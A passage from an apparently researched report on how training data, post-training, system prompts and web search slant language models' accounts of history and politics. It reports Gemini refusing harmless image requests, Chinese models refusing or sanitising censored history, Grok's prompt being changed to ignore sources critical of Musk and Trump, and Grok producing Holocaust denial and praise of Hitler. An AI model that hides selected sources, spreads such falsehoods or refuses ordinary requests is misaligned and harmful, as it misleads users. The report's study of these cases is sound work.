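The paper spent nearly a year and a half in review, and companies had mostly retired the models it tested by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time. This model was no more neutral than the others, since its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Comparing languages only detects a slant that is stronger in one language than in another, so it would miss a distortion of history that a model repeats to the same degree in every language.

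*Cross-National Audit* reports that local-language answers were again more favourable where the press was less free. This time the researchers left out every question that a model refused to answer in either language, because judges usually rate a refusal below a real answer. That affects some models much more than others, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

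The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, but some of that increase may come from how the models were tested. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much as the older ones. A match anywhere in the reply counts, so a longer reply has more chances to contain one.

### From present leaders to the past

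The studies of state media concern leaders, institutions and political systems, so applying their findings to history is an inference. That inference is fairly safe where a government scripts accounts of the past as well as the present. The researchers found that documents mentioning either Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, both long dead, matched state-coordinated text at least twice as often as Chinese documents in general.

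The inference is weaker for the American Civil War. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. In the South around 1920, the United Daughters of the Confederacy arguably met the first two conditions, with Rutherford's guide to textbooks keeping the wording consistent. But English is the most common language in the training data, and the Daughters couldn't stop opposing accounts from being published elsewhere, so their version has always had competition.

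*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* is closer to the subject because it tests historical claims directly. The researchers asked thirteen models about fourteen statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement was that Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Another was that the Treaty of Trianon, which gave Transylvania to Romania, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. A professional medievalist helped phrase the statements. Each model had to answer yes or no, rate its agreement from 1 to 10, and then write a structured essay, which another language model rated on the same scale.

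For each statement, the researchers measured how much the answers in one language agreed with the most common answer across all models and languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on the population of Transylvania. Answers in Russian scored 0.31 on whether a Roman population and culture survived in the region after the Roman army left. They scored only 0.15 on whether the early contributions to people's welfare by Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist ruler, were "irrefutable".

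The researchers attribute these differences to national narratives in the training text, but they didn't examine any training text or change it, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. Wording may explain part of the difference. The Hungarian census of 1910 recorded a little over half of Transylvania's people as Romanian speakers. Whether that made the region "predominantly" Romanian depends on how large a majority the word implies, and its Hungarian translation may imply a larger one than the English does.

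The format mattered as well. Models often answered yes to a statement and then rated it low, or answered no and rated it high. The instructions did not allow "it depends", the answer a historian would want to give to several of these claims. A model with no settled position has to choose a side, so a changed answer may reflect the forced choice more than a change in position.

Even in the same language and format, answers changed from one attempt to the next. The researchers asked each yes-or-no question four times at temperature 1. Models gave the same answer every time on 75% of questions in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. If every question were equally uncertain, even a model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time would answer consistently on only about 75% of them, because 0.93 to the fourth power is about 0.75. The changes probably cluster on a few claims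 where the training text is divided, but a reader who asks a question once can't tell whether it involves one of those claims.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Developers train a period model only on text from before a chosen year, which makes it a cleaner test of what the training text contributes. An ordinary model asked to pretend that the year is 1913 has still learned from later text. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who can't forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. They and their colleagues trained a family of period models, Ranke-4B, from scratch with different cutoff years.

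Two other teams have published detailed accounts of similar models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which was trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Its training text stops at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

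| Model | Text ends in | Tokens of text | How it learned to answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | several years from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | further training on text from before the cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | answers built from the words of old passages |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | old manuals and reference books, then ratings from a modern model |

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult, partly because library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began. TypewriterLM's training text therefore included a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, with a passage on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An early version of the model could explain that the act abolished segregation. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

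*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a worse failure with a Chinese model whose training text was supposed to end in 1840. A program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. For the Civil War, later text is most likely to leak in through a modern edition of a general's 1880s memoir, with a historian's introduction explaining what the general left out.

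Modern post-training can also introduce later ideas. Developers have to teach a base model to answer questions, usually with examples from present-day people or models. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained it to produce answers that scored well. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not its opinions, but the developers acknowledge that this changed its behaviour in anachronistic ways. A smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. If Claude also gave higher ratings to answers that condemned slavery, talkie would have learned to condemn it, regardless of what people wrote in 1930.

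Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting TypewriterLM's sample answers to words from an old passage and common words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. A developer who excludes modern vocabulary this way can therefore still end up with a selection of old sentences that reflects modern choices.

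Both models also have fairly poor factual recall. Luo and colleagues asked them about well-known events from before their cutoffs and required the right year and some correct detail. TypewriterLM met this standard for at most 6.2% of the events and talkie for 34.5%. If either model left emancipation out of an account of the war, the reason could be the books it was trained on or poor recall.

Both teams warn that their models can produce offensive text, but neither has published its model's answers about slavery or the Civil War, so their reports don't show whether a period model repeats the Lost Cause. Talkie is well suited to testing this because its developers also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Researchers could give the base versions of both models the same opening, such as "The cause of the late war between the States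 was", and collect a few hundred continuations from each. Any large difference would have to come from the training text.

Liu ran a similar experiment on Chinese history with three small models that had the same design and training and differed only in how late their books ran. Liu measured how improbable accounts of events after 1840 were under each model, compared with earlier events and with a modern model. On this measure, later events scored 1.33 times as high as earlier ones for the model whose books stopped at 1840, and 1.16 times as high for the model that also had later court records. The two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s, when the extra records start. The probabilities these models assigned closely followed the coverage of their sources.

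### Period prejudice

The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* repeat the prejudices of their sources. Kocur trained them only on the collection that ends in 1918, and warns that they produce antisemitic statements. These are base models, so the statements can't come from post-training. Later text is also an unlikely source, since Kocur estimates that less than 0.4% of the collection dates from after 1918.

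Kocur chose the text for its date, language and legibility rather than its opinions, so a model can evidently learn a period's hostility along with its spelling. But such a warning doesn't establish latent bias, because the prejudice would have to appear after neutral prompts too.

### What American books of 1866 to 1930 would teach

American books from the two generations after the Civil War would give a model conflicting accounts of the war's cause. Ulysses S. Grant, in his *Personal Memoirs* (1885–86), attributed the war to slavery, as did James Ford Rhodes, one of the best-known historians of the period, in lectures he published in 1913. Jefferson Davis, in *The Rise and Fall of the Confederate Government* (1881), called slavery only an incident of the conflict, much as Pollard and Stephens had. The Beards' economic theory appeared in 1927, before talkie's training cutoff but after TypewriterLM's.

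Many other books avoided the question. In the 1880s the *Century Magazine* ran a long and popular series in which officers from both armies described their battles, and its editors asked them to leave politics out. The War Department's 128 volumes of official records consist mostly of orders, reports and letters about military operations. A model trained on these texts would give much more detail about the fighting at Gettysburg than about the causes of the war, even if everything in the texts were true.

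The books would probably mislead a model more about slavery itself than about the cause of the war. U. B. Phillips's *American Negro Slavery* (1918), a standard scholarly work for decades, described plantations as mostly mild places and assumed that Black people were inferior. Black writers had already disputed this picture, including Frederick Douglass in his last autobiography (1881) and George Washington Williams in a history of Black soldiers a few years later. But such books were a small part of what American publishers produced.

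This complicates the prediction that a period model should reproduce the Lost Cause. Such a model could correctly give slavery as the cause of the war and still describe slavery much as Pollard did. Its answers could also depend on which library supplied its books. TypewriterLM's books come from Massachusetts, and most large American publishers were in northern cities, so its text may well contain more Union memoirs than Confederate ones. A fair test would have separate questions on the cause of secession, the treatment of enslaved people, and whether the Confederate cause was honourable.

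### Why today's models don't simply repeat those books

The most obvious reason is that old books are a small part of modern training text. CulturaX contains 6.3 trillion tokens across all its languages. TypewriterLM's whole collection of old text would make up less than 1% of the total if added to CulturaX, and talkie's larger collection would make up about 4%. Most of what a modern model learns about the war was written after Stampp and others had changed how historians saw slavery.

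The overall share can be misleading, though. State-coordinated text made up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents but up to 24% of those that named certain leaders and institutions. Old books may likewise make up much more of the text about a minor Confederate general than of the text about the war as a whole, because they are free to copy and local history websites often reprint them. If so, a model should follow modern historians on the causes of secession but sound more like a veterans' magazine on an obscure colonel. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could search an open training collection for wording from Pollard, Early and Rutherford, using the method that found the scripted news.

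Modern writers also quote Lost Cause claims to reject them. A model trained on an article about myths that quotes "the South fought for states' rights" learns the claim together with the rebuttal. These rebuttals appear in the training text mainly where someone is discussing the myth. That may be why all three models in LLMpedia rejected the Lost Cause when it was the subject of the article, while GPT-5-mini sometimes left out slavery when the subject was the Civil War.

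The wording of a question probably helps too, because most people ask in modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions on everyday topics, such as cooking and caring for animals, in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66% to 54%. The questions were not political, but the results show how much a model depends on a question matching the style of its training text. A model that gives a student the modern account of the Civil War might give an older one to a user who writes like a Confederate veteran.

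Finally, developers train their models further after pretraining, and may correct whatever remains of the older account. Testing a modern base model could show whether that correction was needed. If most of its continuations already give slavery as the main cause of secession, then the writing of historians and web authors over the past seventy years had mostly corrected the older account before post-training began.

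## What later training and hidden instructions change

When developers post-train a base model to answer questions reliably, they also teach it, often unintentionally, which facts to include in an answer.

### How examples, ratings and principles change an answer

Post-training usually begins with sample answers, which the model learns to predict just as it learned to predict web pages. If the samples about wars nearly always cover causes, battles and casualties, the model's answer about Sherman's march will probably cover them too, and may have no room for Ebenezer Creek.

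Next, raters usually choose the better of two answers. Some developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the main model until its answers score well. Others train the main model directly on the raters' choices.

Both methods can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Suppose raters prefer the answer that mentions emancipation in 60 pairs out of 100, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Developers normally add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the earlier model. In theory, training then multiplies the model's odds of mentioning emancipation by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that mentioned emancipation in half its answers before training would then mention it in about 98 out of 100, though real training often stops short of this.

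Some developers also replace some of the human ratings with those of a model, which compares two answers against a list of written principles and picks the one that fits better. The effect on which historical facts an answer includes can be hard to predict. A principle against dwelling on violence would favour leaving out the drownings, while one about respect for victims would favour including them.

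The system prompt is part of the text a model continues, so its instructions make some words more likely, as the wording of a question does. A company can change the prompt for every user within minutes, without retraining the model, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

### Training a model towards one party

The clearest evidence of what post-training can do comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, set some aside for testing, and expanded each of the others into 25 rewordings. From these they built eleven training sets, across which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets, using either sample answers alone or sample answers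 followed by one or two methods based on preferences or rewards.

The score is the share of answers that matched the Democrats' majority, out of all those that matched either party's. For Llama 3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mix of sample answers. The pretraining was identical each time, so it can't explain the difference.

The models also exaggerated the mix of examples on questions that the training covered. If 70% of the examples were Democratic, more than 70% of their partisan answers were too. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but less strongly, which matters for history because no developer can write sample answers about every event. When the models reasoned before answering, they still followed the mix, but the exaggeration mostly disappeared.

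Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the slant. A second round of sample answers, split about evenly between the parties, left every version of the model roughly balanced. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was less effective, since a strongly partisan model changed little with an even split and needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. Smaller models that learned from the slanted ones also acquired the slant, even when the training material contained no opinion questions.

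The training sets in this experiment contained only multiple-choice opinions. Commercial post-training also covers coding, arithmetic and much more, so its political content may have less influence. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and the leanings of their post-training data. The multiple-choice experiment therefore shows that post-training can give a model a strong slant, but not that it usually does.

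### Comparing a model before and after

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested eleven base and post-trained models on 89 political statements. They worded each statement three ways, one of which reversed its political position, asked for a response in ten ways, and repeated everything three times, which produced 88,110 responses. The post-trained models generally leaned further left than the base models, but the results often changed with the wording.

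On their scale, −1 is fully left and +1 fully right. A model that agrees with every statement scores 0, because it endorses both sides equally. That score is reasonable for a model with no consistent ideology, but it means an incoherent base model can look neutral. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the same problem. Base models often ramble or ignore the question, so a slant they already have may become measurable only after post-training. The paper adds that even a real shift during post-training need not be deliberate, because raters may apply the norms around them or guess what their employer wants.

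Bladon and Bent found that Alibaba's post-trained Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In one of several checks on this result, they let the model explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing. The odds fell to about 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices were almost evenly split. The original figure therefore overstates the bias a user would see in a written answer.

They also used a system prompt to tell Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, which cut the odds in China's favour from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1 when it was asked which country had acted more justifiably. In another check, they replaced the real countries with invented ones, and Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Qwen can't have learned facts about countries that don't exist, so part of the preference must come from how the names sound.

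### Reward models that learned from facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined reward models to find out which part of post-training causes a leftward shift. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

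The researchers then trained new reward models without human preferences, teaching them to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts about science, named people and places, and everyday life, after removing the little political content they found. They trained models of three sizes on each collection, and in eleven of the twelve combinations the models still favoured left-leaning statements.

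One possible explanation is that false statements and right-wing statements share a feature of style, such as using more negatives. A simple program based only on short word sequences showed a similar bias on one of the four collections but not on the others, so style explains at most part of the result. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause.

The results by topic make it unlikely that the models were simply following the evidence. When the effect of each topic is added to the overall effect, the models trained on facts leaned left most on labour unions (0.23 points of reward) and less on climate change (0.07). They leaned right on the death penalty (0.15) and slightly right on taxation (0.03). Basic facts about science don't settle whether unions do more good than harm. The models may instead have learned during pretraining that some political statements tend to appear near reliable-sounding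 text, but nobody has shown this.

### Is a left-leaning slant inevitable?

Developers say they aim to make models helpful, harmless and honest. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In his view, harmlessness as developers apply it means avoiding harm, unfairness and exclusion, concerns that matter most to the left. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty means following the best evidence, which the far right is more likely to reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that researchers who treat the resulting lean as a defect are arguing against making models safe and truthful.

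He is right that a model shouldn't change a well-supported answer to make its political scores more even. A model should still say that the first seven states seceded over slavery, even if one party's voters are less likely to accept it. Developers also choose which values to train, and that choice has political effects.

Hagendorff's premises support a tendency toward left-leaning answers, but they don't make it inevitable. Honest answers often contradict the left as well. More than a third of the contested events in HistoricalMisinfo come from China, Russia and the Soviet Union, so an honest model will often have to correct the official histories of communist governments. Hagendorff cites the results from Fulay and colleagues as support and suggests that scientific consensus explains them, but the large effect on unions and the reversal on the death penalty don't fit that explanation.

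Avoiding harm doesn't determine which facts to select either. A writer who cares about harm could stress the families who lost their winter food to Sherman's army, or the soldiers who might have died in a longer war.

Some companies have tried to move their models away from the left. Hagendorff mentions Meta, which said it wanted its Llama models to articulate both sides of contentious issues, and Elon Musk's xAI, which promoted its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Such efforts don't always succeed. In March 2025, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok rated Donald Trump negatively and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very favourably, although Musk was publicly attacking Zelenskyy at the time.

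Liu and colleagues moved a model so far to the right that it never gave the Democratic answer. Hagendorff could reply that a model trained only to agree with Republicans isn't aligned in his sense. That reply would defend his argument only if no honest and harmless model could lean right, which is what he has to prove. LLMpedia's conservative editor is a better test because it shows that a right-leaning selection of facts can be about as accurate as a left-leaning one.

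### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that it refused to show white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

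Both the images and the explanation suggest that a correction by Google caused the error. Photographs and paintings of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men, so a model that followed its training material would have made the opposite mistake, if any. Raghavan's post doesn't specify whether Google changed the image model itself or the instructions around it.

The correction made sense for a picture of someone walking a dog, where any ethnicity is plausible, but not for a picture of people at a particular time and place. A rule to present several perspectives on every question would similarly create false balance in written answers where the evidence is settled.

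### Grok's instructions and the Holocaust

Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how users discovered in February 2025 that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had made the change, and said the company had reversed it. This is an unusually clear case of selection by system prompt, because the instruction excluded certain sources without telling Grok to write anything false. A user who saw only the answer couldn't have noticed the exclusion.

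In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Training text could explain a wrong answer about South Africa, but it is unlikely to explain why the subject suddenly appeared in answers about baseball.

Around the same time, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews, and suggested that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. The figure is well documented, and Czopek calls the reply Holocaust denialism. The cause is less clear. Grok attributed the reply to a "programming error" and a rogue employee, according to The Independent, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and Grok may have repeated xAI's announcement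 about South Africa. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change was responsible.

The evidence is stronger for what happened in July. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over a holiday weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI also added an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On Tuesday, 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and recommended his methods. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims the same day.

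xAI blamed an update "independent of the underlying language model" that had been active for 16 hours, in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder adds that, according to the company, an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X. The "politically incorrect" line had been in place for well over 16 hours, so xAI may have been describing a different change, or the two may have acted together. Either way, the company's account and the timing both suggest that instructions set off the behaviour.

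However, an instruction can't make a model repeat antisemitic tropes it has never encountered. xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X, and the new instructions probably made Grok more likely to use the language of some of those posts. According to Willison (2025), xAI later told Grok to answer from its own "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

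Another case, in November, involved no known instruction. A user asked about the gas chambers at Auschwitz in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Grok replied in French that the crematorium plans showed facilities for disinfection against typhus, a claim long associated with Holocaust denial (Euronews, 2025). According to PBS, French prosecutors added the statement to an existing investigation of X, and Grok later retracted it. The thread may have led Grok to produce similar content, which would make this a case of prompted bias, but training text or an undisclosed instruction could also have contributed.

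### Chinese models and restricted history

Chinese law requires developers to restrict what their models write. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules that took effect in August 2023, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a public service that could influence opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials then check how models respond to politically sensitive questions. According to CEIAS, a research institute, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

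Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including events and people that the government censors. They asked most of the models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The answers that Chinese models did give could also mislead. One falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese weapons scientist. Another explained internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the blocking of foreign websites, which is closer to sanitisation than to outright falsehood. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models.

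These differences became smaller when the questions were in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models remained much larger than the gap between languages. This suggests that Chinese-language training text isn't the only cause. The models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models aren't just more hesitant in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused least.

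These comparisons don't rule out training text as the cause. Censors remove sensitive material from the Chinese web, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the most sensitive questions. ChatGLM began as an academic project, which might explain its openness. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't show that the law caused the refusals. But a gap in the training text would more naturally lead to vague or invented answers than to polite refusals.

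*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested whether a model assigned more probability to true statements than to false ones on 31 facts that the Chinese government restricts. The model assigned much more probability to the true statement that the government sent troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989 than to a false alternative. For the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre, the false alternative was more probable by a similarly large margin. The model had evidently learned about the killings, so a lack of information can't explain a refusal to discuss them. The second result is harder to interpret, because Chinese websites seldom mention their own censorship and the model may have learned little about it.

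*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen. After the researchers trained the base model to reproduce the post-trained model's internal activity on ordinary text, the two still differed sharply on prompts that are sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap, so the gap isn't a general effect of post-training. The method can't show whether Alibaba intended the difference. The same prompts stood out in an early DeepSeek base model, which suggests that some of the sensitivity may begin before post-training.

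Sometimes a restriction appears in a model's written reasoning. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to rate Xi Jinping, its reasoning included a note to acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". The answer then praised Xi's leadership. Such a note is better evidence of a trained rule than the praise alone, because the model could have copied the praise from the news.

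Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which makes it possible to study the model without the filters in its official app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that these filters interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive subjects. A downloaded copy lacks them but still censors itself, so some of the censorship must be in the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this behaviour persists across languages and passes to models trained on R1's output.

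Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship through further training. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to retrain R1. The new model, R1-1776, answered the questions and kept R1's reasoning ability. This shows that later training can reverse the refusals. The retraining could also have supplied some of the missing facts, so the result doesn't show that R1 already had them all.

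### Comparing models by country

Chang and colleagues asked models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral to rate six national leaders from 1 to 5. Home-country bias did not fully explain the ratings. DeepSeek's model rated Xi higher than the Western models did, especially in Chinese, but it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi. It also rated Taiwan and Japan above China. Mistral's model did not give Macron the highest rating of the four. All four models rated Joe Biden positively and Trump negatively.

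The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training text includes a lot of Western journalism, while its guardrails, the rules that constrain its answers, protect Xi. That would explain the pattern, but the ratings alone can't confirm it, because favourable Chinese news coverage would also raise Xi's score, and most in Chinese.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found even less difference between countries. They had four models from the same companies write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics and rate how much they agreed with one another's statements. When the models were not told who had written a statement, agreement usually averaged above 90%. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's model agreed only 56% with Grok's statements.

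The ratings fell when the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", and they fell most for DeepSeek's model. The model gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person", but 0% when the person was Chinese. Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should support the official position. The researchers would have missed this rule if they had never mentioned nationality.

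The closest comparison for history is Celli and Samal's *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which asked three American and three Chinese models to describe Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France every fifty years from 1600 to 2000. For each date, the models coded population, territory, social structure and the main source of elite power, such as force, control of opinion or wealth. The Chinese models chose force more often, while the American models tended to choose wealth. Celli and Samal interpret this as a sign that models reflect the culture in which companies develop them.

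The evidence is limited because each model was run only once, and one of the "American" models, R1-1776, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained by Perplexity. The table shows how closely the models' codes correlated, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Models compared | Elite power | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese models (three pairs) | 0.46 to 0.82 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| Two American models (three pairs) | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
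| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-1776 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Yi-1.5 and Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-1776 share their pretraining, yet their answers about territory agreed less than those of any other pair. Political retraining is unlikely to have changed a model's estimate of France's size in 1750. Random variation between single runs is a likelier cause, and it could also account for much of the difference on elite power. Factual errors add to the noise. Of the 24 errors researchers found in the Chinese models' answers, 21 came from Yi-1.5, the smallest of the three, whose answers placed the Qing dynasty in power in China in 1600, decades too early.

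The main problem is that a model's country of origin combines many influences, and better measurements wouldn't solve it. Chinese and American companies differ in their training text, the people who rate answers, the laws they follow, the customers they want and the money they can spend. Suppose a Chinese model attributes the American Civil War to a struggle between industrialists and planters, much as the Beards did. It could have learned this from Chinese textbooks with a Marxist approach or from sample answers written to satisfy a regulator, and the answer would look the same either way.

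To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. Waight and colleagues isolated the effect of training text by adding scripted news to Llama 2's training and keeping the post-training the same. Comparing the base and finished versions of one model isolates the effect of post-training, if the test works equally well on both.

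## AI-written encyclopedias and web search as sources of history

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a slant can also come from pages the model wasn't trained on. Typically, the model turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software gives the model passages from the top-ranked pages. The model then writes its answer from those passages and what it learned in training.

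Each step of a web search selects facts. A model that searches for "Sherman's March atrocities" will get different pages from one that searches for "Sherman's March strategy". If the software gives the model three pages and all three describe burned barns, the answer will probably leave out the freed people who followed the army. Retrieval can also improve an answer, for example by supplying the text of the secession declarations to a model that tends to omit them.

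An ordinary search engine lets the user choose from ten titles and perhaps notice that they disagree. Chatbots with live search "parse and repackage information themselves", according to Columbia Journalism Review, so the user may never see the disagreement.

Some publishers exploit this. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots more than human readers. Later in 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots answered all of its test questions, including some they had previously declined. Web search improved some answers, but the chatbots also drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations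 (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)).

### Grokipedia and its debt to Wikipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model Grok writes and revises. Elon Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised a more truthful alternative. Unlike LLMpedia's articles, which models wrote from memory, Grokipedia's articles cite web pages, and many began as Wikipedia text.

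Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 launch articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% had a notice at the foot that Grok had adapted the content from Wikipedia. On a computed score of how similar the passages were in meaning, where 1 is identical, articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and articles without it 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

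Grokipedia sometimes copied Wikipedia articles without their sources. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had none of the Wikipedia article's 22 references.

The share of copied articles varied by subject. In a random sample of 30,000, most articles on biology, technology and sport carried the notice, while most on history, warfare, politics and people's lives did not. Readers are therefore more likely to get Grok's own version when they look up history than when they look up biology. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice.

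*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examined which Wikipedia pages Grok included in Grokipedia. With other features held constant, a page had a 0.5% chance of inclusion if few people read it and an 83% chance if it was among the most read. Among the included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references or with recent disputes between editors. The researchers counted a page as rewritten if it lacked the notice, but the power station example shows that this is only a rough guide.

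### The sources Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated. Sources listed as generally reliable make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis. For sources listed as generally unreliable, the figures are 2.9% and 5.4%. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

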